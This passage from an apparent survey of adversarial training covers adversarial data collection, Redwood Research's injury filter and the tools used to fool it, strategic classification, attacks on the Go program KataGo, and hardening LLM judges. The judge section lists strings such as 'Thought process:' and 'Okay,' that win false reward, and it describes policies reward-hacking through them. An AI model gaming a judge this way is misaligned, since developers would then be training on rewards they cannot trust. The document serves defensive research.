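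For the test, the team and five other researchers wrote 1,000 statements about the same paragraphs without a model present, and later removed 21 with unclear labels. With four rounds of data, training on the ordinary statements gave the highest accuracy. After 20 rounds, the model trained on statements written against the updated model reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, whose accuracy was therefore roughly 79%. People scored 93.2%.

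Updating the model seems to have led writers to vary their methods. The fixed model was as easy to fool in the last round as in the first, and statements written against it were slightly more alike than ordinary ones. Statements written against the updated model were less alike and longer, averaging 12.1 words compared with 10.1. They also contained fewer clues to the label, which a classifier without access to the paragraph predicted correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for ordinary statements.

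The adversarial statements cost about twice as much as ordinary ones, but Wallace and colleagues still thought they were better value because accuracy with ordinary data soon levelled off.

These results conflict less with those of Kaushik and colleagues than they first appear to. In Kaushik's question-answering study, workers faced one fixed model for a single round, and the BERT training set held only three or four questions per passage. Wallace's team had about 700 training statements per paragraph by the end, and tested on the same paragraphs. On the two outside test sets they tried, none of the three kinds of data improved the starting model's results. Neither study found that adversarial collection reliably helps on unfamiliar material.

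The results also depend on which model the writers try to fool. Questions written to fool BERT prepared RoBERTa for other adversarial questions better than ordinary questions did, but questions written to fool ELECTRA gave ELECTRA no such advantage. Wallace's team collected their statements using RoBERTa models, then trained a different model, ALBERT, on them. ALBERT scored 85.8% after training on the updated-model data and 83.1% after training on the ordinary data, making about 16% fewer errors with the former. Part of the original gain was probably specific to the kind of model the writers had been fooling.

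### Edits that change the correct label

One remedy that Kaushik and colleagues suggest for the skewed questions is to have workers edit existing ones until the model fails, instead of inventing new ones. Contrast sets and counterfactual rewrites also begin with existing text, but the editor changes it just enough to change the correct label. Researchers use contrast sets for testing and counterfactual rewrites for training. An invented pair of film reviews shows the idea:

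- "I expected the film to drag, and it did." (negative)
- "I expected the film to drag, but it never did." (positive)

A classifier that treats "drag" as a sign of a bad review labels the first review correctly, but only because of that word. If the training data includes both reviews, this shortcut mislabels the second, so the classifier has to learn to use the second half of the sentence.

A model that gives both reviews the same label shows the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found in robust image classifiers. In earlier work, Kaushik found that training on counterfactual rewrites improved results on data from other sources. The rewrites need some variety, though, because if most editors simply add "never", a classifier may learn that "never" means a good review.

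### Redwood's injury filter

For some systems a single failure could be a catastrophe, and average accuracy is a poor measure of how often that will happen. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined this problem using a harmless substitute for catastrophe. A language model continued three sentences of fan fiction with a fourth. A classifier had to block the fourth sentence if it introduced an injury, meaning anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. An injury that got past the classifier counted as a catastrophe.

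The team trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled story snippets, then added adversarial samples from three sources, including contractors and the language model GPT-3. The contractors wrote snippets by hand while watching the classifier's score, and could submit one if they believed it contained an injury and the score was below 0.05. GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted.

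For the third source, contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. The tool also listed possible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. In one recorded session, the score of a sentence about searching through a hundred bodies fell from 0.67 to 0.002 in 23 minutes.

Labellers found an injury in 46% of the 1,492 handwritten training snippets, 21% of the 12,514 paraphrases and 62% of the 4,904 tool-assisted snippets. Many snippets were therefore not the failures the team was looking for. To keep the comparison fair, the team removed an ordinary snippet for every adversarial one it added.

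#### A very strict threshold

The threshold is the highest estimated probability of injury at which the classifier still accepts a sentence. The team wanted it as low as possible without making the stories noticeably worse, so they asked people to compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones. A win rate of 50% would mean no difference, and the team required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to stay above 48%. This allowed thresholds between 0.17% and 0.21%, so the filter would block a sentence with an estimated 0.3% chance of injury.

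At these thresholds, the classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets and more than half of the sentences that the story generator proposed. These rejections do little harm when the generator can write another sentence. An email filter can't replace a rejected message, so at the same error rate it would send about a quarter of good messages to the junk folder.

The team tested the classifiers on 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The classifier without adversarial training and the one with all three kinds each missed two of these. The estimated share of injurious sentences in the filtered output was 0.0030% without adversarial training and 0.0022% with it, a difference well within the margin of error. The test was too small to detect even a halving of the true miss rate, which would have lowered the expected count only from two to one. Most of the reliability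 on ordinary stories came from the strict threshold.

#### How long people needed to find a failure

Adversarial training had a visible effect when contractors attacked the classifiers directly. The table gives the average time they needed to find one adversarial example, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
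| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The test was adaptive because contractors could watch the live score of the classifier they were attacking, though they didn't know which classifier it was. But the attackers and the tool were much the same as in training, so the result doesn't show how the classifier would perform against an unfamiliar method. Doubling the time per failure doubles the work for an opponent who needs thousands of failures, but 26 minutes is still very little for one who needs a single failure.

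Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so adversarial training had probably left old weaknesses in place and created few new ones. A researcher who rated ten failures per classifier, without knowing which classifier they came from, judged that the failures also became somewhat milder. Many of the failures that contractors found later only implied an injury. Labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial snippets, compared with 0.39% of ordinary ones, and the labelling form for the test mistakenly lacked an "unsure" option, so some of the counted failures were borderline cases.

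But clear failures remained. After about an hour with the tool, one researcher got past the filter with a sentence that began "His heart exploded, and he died instantly". Contractors had not been finding failures like this, so the classifier had few to learn from.

In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Ziegler, posting as dmz, wrote that the project's results were weaker than hoped and that the team's first announcement had been too positive. The classifier had barely learned the examples meant to make it robust. With the threshold at 0.5, it labelled over 99% of held-out tool-assisted snippets harmless, although most such snippets in the training data contained injuries. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from recognising telltale signs of the contractors' attacks.

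He also thought the team should have updated the model far more often. They updated it only once while collecting the tool-assisted snippets, and many contractors kept reusing the same simple tactics. This fits Wallace and colleagues' finding that writers vary their statements more when the model keeps changing.

### Text written by language models

Language models can produce deceptive text much faster than contractors, but someone still has to establish the correct label. Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to write adversarial examples and gave up. They had no automatic way to check for injuries, so they rewarded the model for text on which two classifiers disagreed. Often the classifiers disagreed because one wrongly flagged a harmless sentence, and the model kept writing similar sentences. A more general difficulty is that if the language model were better than the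 classifier at recognising injuries, the developers could use it to build a better classifier.

A developer can get around part of this by asking a language model to disguise text whose label is already known. But the rewriting may change which label is correct. Redwood told GPT-3 to preserve any implication of injury, yet labellers found injuries in only about a fifth of the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. Selecting accepted paraphrases makes this worse, since the classifier is more likely to accept one that no longer implies an injury. The labels still need to be checked by people, or at least by a checker that doesn't share the classifier's mistakes.

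The detector that Chai and colleagues presented in December 2025 uses a language model differently, as part of the defence. When a post arrives, LLaMA writes several paraphrases of it, and a group of base detectors scores the original and each paraphrase. The system combines the scores into one verdict. The paraphrases are meant to recover the plain meaning of a post that someone may have disguised.

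Suppose a disguised threat gets a harmfulness score of 0.2, while four paraphrases each get 0.8. The average of all five scores is 0.68, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 flags the post. This works if the paraphrases keep the meaning and the detectors judge most of them correctly. Chai and colleagues prove that the chance of a correct verdict has a lower limit, which rises with the number of paraphrases.

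The full system replaces the simple average with learned weights. It tends to give more weight to paraphrases the base detectors agree about and to detectors whose scores vary little between paraphrases. For adversarial training, the developers generate altered texts with existing attack methods, then alternate between training the base detectors and training the part that assigns the weights. They use separate data for the two because detectors look more reliable than they are when scoring texts they were trained on.

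Combining several detectors gives limited protection by itself. Chai and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial texts made for one kind of network also fooled two others, with success rates of 84.9% and 90.2%. The paraphrases are meant to remove the wording that the attack depends on. This should work well against misspellings and lookalike letters, but it may work less well against euphemisms. LLaMA could turn "send you to heaven" into "take you to paradise", which the detectors might also miss.

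The team tested the detector on hate speech, rumours and extremist content, and reported better accuracy under both known and new attacks. Calling an attack new doesn't show whether the test was static or adaptive, because a synonym attack can be new to a detector without being designed around how it works. An adaptive attacker would run every candidate post through the whole system, including the paraphrasing, and keep rewriting until the combined score fell below the threshold. The best candidates would be posts whose paraphrases also look harmless, and an attacker with a copy of LLaMA could search for those without querying the platform.

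## Opponents who choose their inputs in response to the defence

A worst-case perturbation is the allowed change that raises a model's loss the most, no matter which mistake results. Most opponents want a particular mistake. A spammer gains when the filter lets spam into the inbox, but not when it blocks a legitimate message. Changing an input can also make it less useful to the opponent. If the spammer deletes the link from a message, the filter may let it through, but readers will have nothing to click on.

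A strategic opponent changes an input x into whichever x′ maximises

(value of the verdict on x′) − (cost of changing x into x′)

The worst-case attacker is a special case who wants only to maximise the model's loss, can make any change in the perturbation set without effort, and can make no other changes. To use the more general description, a defender needs to know what the opponent wants and how difficult each change is, but can then ignore attacks that nobody would want to make or that would be too difficult.

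### A game in which the defender moves first

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, studied people who alter their own data to get a better decision. In their school admissions example, the number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, but once parents know a school counts books, they can fill the attic with books nobody reads. This doesn't change the child's ability, so the correct label stays the same.

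Their model is a game between a defender, called Jury, and an opponent, called Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant knows the classifier and the cost of every change to the input, and makes the most profitable one. Jury succeeds when the verdict on the altered input matches the true label of the original. A good classifier therefore gives the right verdicts on altered inputs, even if it would give wrong ones on unaltered data. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, because one player has to commit first. According to *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020), Brückner and Scheffer proposed one of the first such models of classification in 2011, with spam filtering in mind.

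Suppose applicants deserve acceptance if their score is at least 1.0. Acceptance is worth 1 to each of them, and raising the score costs 2 per unit without making anyone more deserving. Nobody will pay more than 1, so nobody moves more than 0.5. A cutoff of 1.0 would let in everyone from 0.5 upward. A cutoff of 1.5 admits exactly those who deserve it, because an applicant at 1.0 can just afford the climb and one at 0.9 would have to pay 1.2. (The applicant at exactly 1.0 breaks even, and the example assumes that such people pay. Hardt and colleagues assume that they stay put.)

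Then someone finds a way to move that costs 0.5 per unit, perhaps by buying the test questions from a tutor. Applicants can now move 2 units for the same money, so anyone who starts at −0.5 or above can pass.

| Cutoff | Lowest original score that passes at 2 per unit | Lowest original score that passes at 0.5 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

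The cutoff of 1.5 depended on the defender knowing what applicants could do. A defender who hears about the tutor can raise the cutoff to 3.0, which makes the rule exact again, but only if everyone can use the tutor. If half of the applicants have never heard of the tutor, no single cutoff is right for both groups. A cutoff of 3.0 turns away applicants in that half who score between 1.0 and 2.5, while a cutoff of 1.5 lets in the tutor's customers from −0.5 upward.

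Even an exact rule can require a lot of effort from the people it is meant to admit. With the cutoff at 1.5, an applicant at 1.3 needs 0.4 units of effort, and one at 1.0 needs as much effort as acceptance is worth. The social burden is the least effort a qualified person needs to get accepted. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) distinguishes it from the effort the person actually makes. The two differ when acceptance takes more effort than it is worth, because the person then makes no effort and stays rejected.

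Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from past decisions, so keeping a rule secret may not remove the need to predict how opponents will respond to it. They accept that some tasks may turn out to need secrecy.

### Estimating the costs

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for a simple kind of cost, called separable. In the simplest case, each possible input is assigned a number, and changing the input costs the new number minus the old one, or nothing if the new number is lower. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books.

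With such costs, a cutoff on cost works as well as any other rule. Contestant will choose the accepted input with the lowest cost, so Jury can also accept every input that costs at least as much without letting anyone else pass. The program takes labelled examples, works out which of them could pass each candidate cutoff at an acceptable cost, and keeps the cutoff with the fewest mistakes.

If each feature takes a fixed amount of effort per unit to change, these amounts alone determine the orientation of the decision boundary, and the data determine only its position. A feature that anyone can change without effort gets no weight, however well it predicted the label before people knew about the rule.

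*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* points out that separable costs of this kind imply that, for any two inputs, changing one into the other is free in at least one direction. Real costs often lack this property. For example, a spammer has to do some work to rewrite an advertisement for watches as one for pills, or the reverse.

Hardt and colleagues also cover opponents who have several routes, each with its own separable cost, and who take the one with the lowest cost. Jury then sets a cutoff for each route and accepts only inputs that clear all of them. The running time grows exponentially with the number of routes, and the method covers only routes that somebody has thought of. For general costs, they proved that even getting very close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational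 Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also considers rules that are only locally optimal.

They tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They chose deliberately rough costs: 1 per standard deviation for removing a web address or gaining followers, and 0.1 per standard deviation for adding words. To test the effect of getting the costs wrong, they trained the classifier on one cost function and had simulated spammers respond according to another. In one test, the two vectors of per-unit costs were about 23 degrees apart, and the spammers' costs could include an extra term that the classifier ignored. The method still beat a standard linear classifier, even when the spammers could make only small changes.

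This is encouraging about ordinary estimation errors, but the errors in the assumed costs were random, and an opponent looks for the error that helps them most. In the admissions example, a true cost 10% above or below the assumed 2 moves the lowest passing score from 1.0 to about 1.05 or 0.94. The tutor created a much larger error by cutting the cost by three quarters.

### Training against what the opponent wants

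*Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) applied the idea to image classifiers. It keeps the usual perturbation set but replaces the attacker's loss with a table of the mistakes the attacker would gain from. For example, someone who tampers with road signs may want drivers' software to read a stop sign as a yield sign, but gain nothing if it reads a speed limit of 70 as 80.

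If the table marks every mistake as valuable, the method is ordinary adversarial training, and if it marks none, the method is training without attacks. A defender who isn't sure of the opponent's goals can collect all the plausible tables in an "incentive uncertainty set" U and train against the worst of them:

min over θ of max over u in U of E[ L(θ, x + δ_u, y) ]

Here u is one table and δ_u is the perturbation that best serves an opponent with that table. In practice, PGD raises the probability of whichever marked class is easiest to reach, whereas the usual attack moves the input away from the correct class. A broad table covers every narrower one inside it, so a network trained against opponents who want any animal to pass as any vehicle is also trained against one who only wants dogs to pass as trucks.

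The next table shows the accuracy of ResNet18, a common network design, on CIFAR-10, which has six classes of animals and four of vehicles. The opponent can change each colour value by up to 8/255. The result for the first goal is an average over randomly chosen goals.

| Opponent's goal | Training | Unaltered images | Opponent with that goal | Opponent who wants any mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
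| One chosen wrong class for each true class | Goal-based | 90.6% | 76.6% | 30.2% |
| | Worst-case | 79.8% | 68.6% | 45.5% |
| Animals as vehicles and vehicles as animals | Goal-based | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |
| | Worst-case | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |
| Animals as other animals, vehicles as other vehicles | Goal-based | 78.9% | 52.5% | 40.7% |
| | Worst-case | 79.8% | 49.6% | 45.5% |

Knowing the opponent's goal helps the defender most when it rules out the mistakes that are hardest to prevent. Attacks on CIFAR-10 usually make the network mistake one animal for another, or one vehicle for another. If the opponent gains only when a dog is classified as a truck, the network no longer has to distinguish dogs from cats under attack, and both its robustness and its ordinary accuracy improve. In the last pair of rows, the opponent wants the mistakes that are easiest to cause, and the defender gains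 only three points.

The gain also depends on how many possible mistakes the defender can rule out by knowing the opponent's goal. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes in 20 categories, so an opponent who wants the model to confuse one category with another can still use about 95% of possible mistakes. On this dataset, goal-based training gained 0.6 points for ResNet18 but lost 0.3 points for VGG, another network design.

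One of the larger gains from goal-based training may be partly due to batch size (the number of images per weight update). On a set of German road signs, ResNet18's accuracy against opponents who swap a sign for another of the same shape was 64.9% with goal-based training and 55.4% with worst-case training. The two methods used different batch sizes because each had worked badly with the other's. When Ehrenberg and colleagues gave goal-based training the batch size used for worst-case training, its accuracy was 57.0%.

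In some games, an opponent that only aims to do harm is not useful to train against. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) includes tests in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. A purely harmful partner can bring the score to zero by sabotaging its own play, which reveals nothing about the other player's weaknesses. Training against adversaries that had to play rationally produced more robust players in another of the games tested.

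### When the assumed goal is wrong

Training against attacks that aim for one chosen wrong class is risky if the opponent is satisfied with any mistake. Accuracy is then 30.2% (last column of the table), about 15 points lower than with ordinary adversarial training. Ehrenberg and colleagues consider this reasonable protection, given that a network trained without attacks scores 0.0%.

They also tested hedging by giving a share of the training attacks randomly chosen goals, which prepares a network for the average opponent much as random noise prepares it for the average perturbation. Against the assumed opponent, the hedged network still did better than an adversarially trained one, even when 80% of its training attacks had random goals. Against the least favourable opponent, it did worse than that network however large the share was.

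An opponent may also know which mistakes the defender left out of training. In a test with the VGG network on CIFAR-10, the defender had trained only against swaps between animals and vehicles, and the attacker went for swaps within each group. Accuracy was 23.8%, compared with 46.4% for an adversarially trained network under the same attack. When the defender had trained only against swaps within each group and the attacker crossed between them, the figures were 48.5% and 56.8%. Training against swaps within groups, which are easier to cause, seems to give some protection against swaps between groups, but training against swaps between groups gives much less protection against swaps within them. A defender who is unsure of the attacker's goal should therefore leave out only the mistakes that are hard to cause, even though goal-based training gains least from leaving those out.

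Defenders can try to infer an attacker's goals from past attacks. When the attacked network had no adversarial training, the class it wrongly chose always matched the attacker's target. With an adversarially trained network, many attacks failed to reach their target, and for opponents with one target per class, the wrongly chosen class matched the target only 54.2% of the time. Comparing the exact perturbation with simulated attacks aimed at each class identified the target every time. This method requires the defender to have both the original and the altered image, and the simulated attackers did not try to hide their goals.

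The approach is easiest to justify when some mistakes benefit no one. Sellers, for example, want their goods to look more expensive, and hardly ever cheaper. Against opponents who only want to move an image up a ranking of classes, goal-based training raised ResNet18's accuracy from 58.5% to 61.0%. Such an opponent can even help the defender by correcting an error that had placed an image too low.

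### Go programs and opponents that keep training

Both these methods need someone to list the opponent's options or goals beforehand. In the board game Go, the rules fix the legal moves and the opponent's goal is to win, but there are far too many sequences of moves to list. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences for Go programs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

Their main subject was KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, measured in visits per move. The team estimated that 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. But in 2023, Wang and colleagues had trained an opponent that beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, although amateurs could easily beat that opponent.

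In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In the cyclic attack, Wang's program gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo incorrectly evaluates the danger to the ring. A person who has seen the attack once can stop it by capturing the small inner group first.

The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. They trained new opponents in games against a fixed copy of the program. The table gives each opponent's total training compute, including that of any earlier opponent it was built from, as a share of the defended program's total.

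| Defence | Opponent | Visits per move for the defended program | Opponent's win rate | Opponent's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Constructed positions, December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Constructed positions, May 2024 | December's cyclic attack | 4,096 | 3% | 11% |
| | December's gift attack | 512 | 0% | 4% |
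| | Another new cyclic attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | The same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Opponent from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Opponent trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | The same | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Original cyclic attack | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
| | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

#### Constructed positions

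KataGo's developer began the first defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play training games from positions built to resemble the cyclic attack. That share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original attack.

Tseng and colleagues then trained two new opponents against the December 2023 version. One used a variant of the cyclic attack. The other exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't capture one in return, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This gift attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

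The developer added positions from both attacks to the training games, and by May 2024 the attacks' win rates had fallen to 3% and 0%. Another new opponent then won 75% of games. It started from an earlier cyclic attack and needed only the equivalent of 293 more days of training on a single V100 chip. That is about 0.7% of the compute used to train KataGo, so the 9% in the table overstates the compute needed by someone who already has an earlier attack.

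#### Repeated rounds

For the second defence, the team alternated between training KataGo and training its opponent for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped rising. Then the opponent trained against the improved KataGo. This process is much like the repeated rounds of data collection that Nie and colleagues ran with human writers, and the results were similar. With enough search, each new version of KataGo nearly always beat the opponents it had trained against, but the next opponent usually found a way to beat it, at least when KataGo searched little.

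The final version of KataGo had no defence training against the last opponent, which won 59% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536. The team also trained two opponents separately, without the intermediate versions of KataGo. These opponents won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. So the defence made attacks harder to find when KataGo could search deeply. It also seems to have weakened ordinary play, because the version from before the nine rounds beat the final one in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

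All of these opponents used some form of cyclic attack, though the rings and the groups inside them differed in size and position. A person who can beat one variant can almost certainly beat the rest, but training KataGo against one variant did not reliably prepare it for the next.

Over the nine rounds, retraining KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the opponents took 5,114. Defending against a known attack therefore takes much less compute than finding one. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. They suggest faster attack methods, and also defences that keep updating while an opponent is trying to learn.

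#### A different architecture

Other Go programs had the same weakness, and most of them used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large groups. The team therefore trained a program that used a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. It won two of three games against professionals.

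The original attack, which wasn't trained against this program, won 2.5% of games against it. After 409 more GPU-days of training, the attack won 78%. (The compute figures in the table are above 100% because the transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training.) This result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks alone cause the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program only plays an opponent with the same weaknesses, but they didn't test this. They also mention ResTNet, a design by other researchers that combines the two kinds of network, which handled a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

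#### How far to trust the costs

The compute figures for the attacks are upper limits, because a better training method might find a winning strategy sooner. A stalled attack is also weak evidence of safety, since the original cyclic opponent made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. One of the separately trained opponents had stalled similarly when the team stopped it, and nobody knows whether it would have succeeded with more training.

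### What carries over from Go

Go is easier for the defender than most tasks in several ways. The program is far better than any person, and an opponent can make only a few hundred moves at each turn. The final score settles who won, so nobody has to check labels by hand as the contractors did for Redwood's injury filter. In principle, playing well against a strange opponent doesn't conflict with playing well against a normal one. Adversarial training failed even with these advantages, which is a reason to expect trouble in tasks without them.

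Knowing the opponent's goal is of no use in Go. One player's gain is the other's loss, so there are no harmless mistakes to leave out of training. A bank that screens loan applications or a shop that prices second-hand goods may be able to leave out many such mistakes.

Attackers in Go can also practise without limit against a copy that never changes, which many real opponents cannot do. Anyone can download KataGo and play millions of games against it in private. Attackers can practise the same way against any published model, and a language model trained against a fixed judge gets similar practice. A company that runs its model on its own servers can limit the number of attempts, close accounts and change the model without notice. Each of these measures raises the opponent's costs in Hardt and colleagues' game.

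The Go defences changed the program's training or network design, but added no separate protective parts. Defences for other systems often do add such parts, which can become targets themselves. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents wrote attacks and defences for a simulated self-driving car and a simulated walking robot over eight rounds. In the fifth and sixth rounds with the walking robot, the attackers shifted towards attacking the new defence itself. Each machine had only one run, so this may not be typical.

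Limiting attackers' practice also does little once someone has published a working attack. A human expert learned several of the attacks on the defended Go programs and carried them out by hand.

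## Hardening language-model judges and reward models

In reinforcement learning, a language model called the policy writes several answers to each question, and the training program scores them and makes high-scoring answers more likely. For arithmetic, a simple rule can score an answer by comparing its final number with the right one. When there are many ways to word a correct answer, developers often use a language-model judge. It reads the question, the policy's answer and a reference answer, then outputs yes for a reward of 1 or no for a reward of 0.

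If the judge accepts a wrong answer, training makes similar wrong answers more common, which is called reward hacking. The policy doesn't have to intend to cheat, because training reinforces whatever the judge accepts. As in Hardt and colleagues' game, the developer moves first by committing to a judge, and the policy then adapts to it over thousands of attempts.

### Empty answers that judges accept

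Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) and consisted of phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting.

The team then tested a range of judges with ten strings: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each string as the whole answer to questions from five sets of problems, three of them mathematical. None of the strings answers any of the questions, so the team counted every yes from a judge as a false positive.

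| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for any string and problem set | Agreement with people on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

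The last column uses Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted the empty strings more than four times as often. A developer who checks a judge only on ordinary answers can easily miss this weakness.

Larger judges were not always safer. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest accepted the fewest empty strings, but it was a poor judge, with an agreement with people of only 0.10. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters gave the best balance between the two, and the false-positive rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

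To build Master-RM-7B, their hardened judge, the team started with 160,000 labelled answers that other researchers had collected, and took 20,000 of the questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote a step-by-step solution to each, and the team kept only the first sentence and labelled it "no". One such sentence says only that the problem requires the mode, median and average of some donations. Opening sentences rarely contain an answer, so the team could label them without the human checking that Redwood's injury filter needed. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples.

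The training data excluded the ten test strings, but the false-positive rate still fell almost to zero, even for punctuation marks, which look nothing like the first sentence of a solution. The extra "no" labels don't seem to have made the judge too strict. On a difficult public test of judges, its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 82.5% for the same model trained on only the original 160,000 examples.

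That second model, "Qwen2.5-7B trained as a judge" in the table, is the control. Its average false-positive rate was already 1.1%, so most of the improvement over plain Qwen2.5-7B came without the truncated solutions, and perhaps partly from different instructions to the judge. The truncated solutions helped mainly with the inputs that still fooled the control. On a set of general reasoning questions, the control accepted "Thought process:" 10.9% of the time, compared with 2.0% for Master-RM-7B.

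Leaving the question out of the judge's instructions can reduce false positives without any training. On grade-school arithmetic, it cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate from 87.6% to 0.0%, since the judge only has to compare an answer with the reference. On the general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and many answers there make no sense without the question.

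### A larger pool of strings

Ten strings are a small test, and Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, used an automated search to find hundreds more. The search looks for short strings that language models are likely to write, because a policy in training could plausibly produce them, and keeps those that change a judge's verdict from no to yes. The team ran the search on six general-purpose models, then tested whether the strings also worked on specialised judges, including Master-RM.

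| Problem set | Master-RM, Zhao's ten strings | Master-RM, larger pool | Control, larger pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.00% | 2.25% | 2.25% |
| MATH (school mathematics) | 0.00% | 9.63% | 10.77% |
| GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) | 0.00% | 8.86% | 9.18% |
| Mixed subjects | 0.02% | 2.33% | 2.48% |

On the larger pool, Master-RM's advantage over the control, again the judge trained without the truncated solutions, is at most 1.1 percentage points. Training on the truncated solutions seems to have protected the judge against the ten strings without giving it much resistance to other kinds of strings.

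The two pools are hard to compare directly because the team counted a question as vulnerable if any string in the pool got a yes from the judge, and that count can only rise as the pool grows. For the judge Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, the most effective string worked on 32.7% of questions. At least one of the top ten worked on 61.5%, rising to 71.0% for the top 70 and 99.85% for all 936.

On the same judge and problem set, Zhao's ten strings covered 68.0%, slightly more than the ten best from the automated search, so the difference between 68.0% and 99.85% is probably due mostly to the number of strings. The search's top ten often worked on the same questions, and ten chosen to work on different questions might have covered more. Pool size can't fully explain Master-RM's result, because its rate on Zhao's ten strings was almost zero. The larger pool must contain some strings that work where those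 ten don't.

Counting a success whenever any of many strings works suits an attacker who can submit many answers to one question. A policy learns habits that it applies to many questions, so the success rate of the best single string is probably a better guide to how much false reward the policy could collect.

Zhao's team and Li's team usually replaced the whole answer with a string. When Li's team instead added the strings to the end of a wrong solution, Master-RM and the control accepted none of them. Omni-Judge, a judge built on Llama-3 8B, accepted at least one for 58.1% of questions.

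Developers could filter out suspicious strings before the judge sees them. The team simulated a strict filter by removing every string that contained special symbols, role labels, references to the answer, or verdict words. In a test on strings found with other model families, the share of questions on which Omni-Judge was vulnerable fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, but for Qwen3-30B it fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%. No filter can ban ordinary words, and Qwen3-30B accepts "Okay," as a complete answer to between 50% and 87% of questions, depending on the problem set.

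### Varied training strings and skewed ones

Li and colleagues also used their strings to harden judges. They sorted the 265 training strings for Omni-Judge into nine classes by form. One class consists of short, ordinary text, and others imitate the formatting marks that separate speakers in a chat. Two classes contain 230 of the strings, and five contain at most two each.

Each version of the judge was fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, half of them correct answers. The versions differed only in the strings that made up the other half. The test used 572 strings from other model families, again scored with the any-of-many count.

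| Strings used in training | False-positive rate on held-out strings | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 100% |
| 5, from five classes | 1.3% | 83.5% |
| 10, covering all nine classes | 4.0% | 100% |
| 20, less evenly spread | 12.5% | 100% |
| 50, with 41 from two classes | 99.9% | 100% |
| The 10 that had worked on the most questions | 98.2% | 100% |
| All 265, sampled as found | 32.3% | 100% |
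| All 265, with equal weight for each class | 10.0% | 100% |

With five strings, the judge had a low false-positive rate but rejected a sixth of correct answers. Ten varied strings gave the best balance between the two kinds of error. Fifty skewed strings left the judge far more vulnerable than it had been without hardening.

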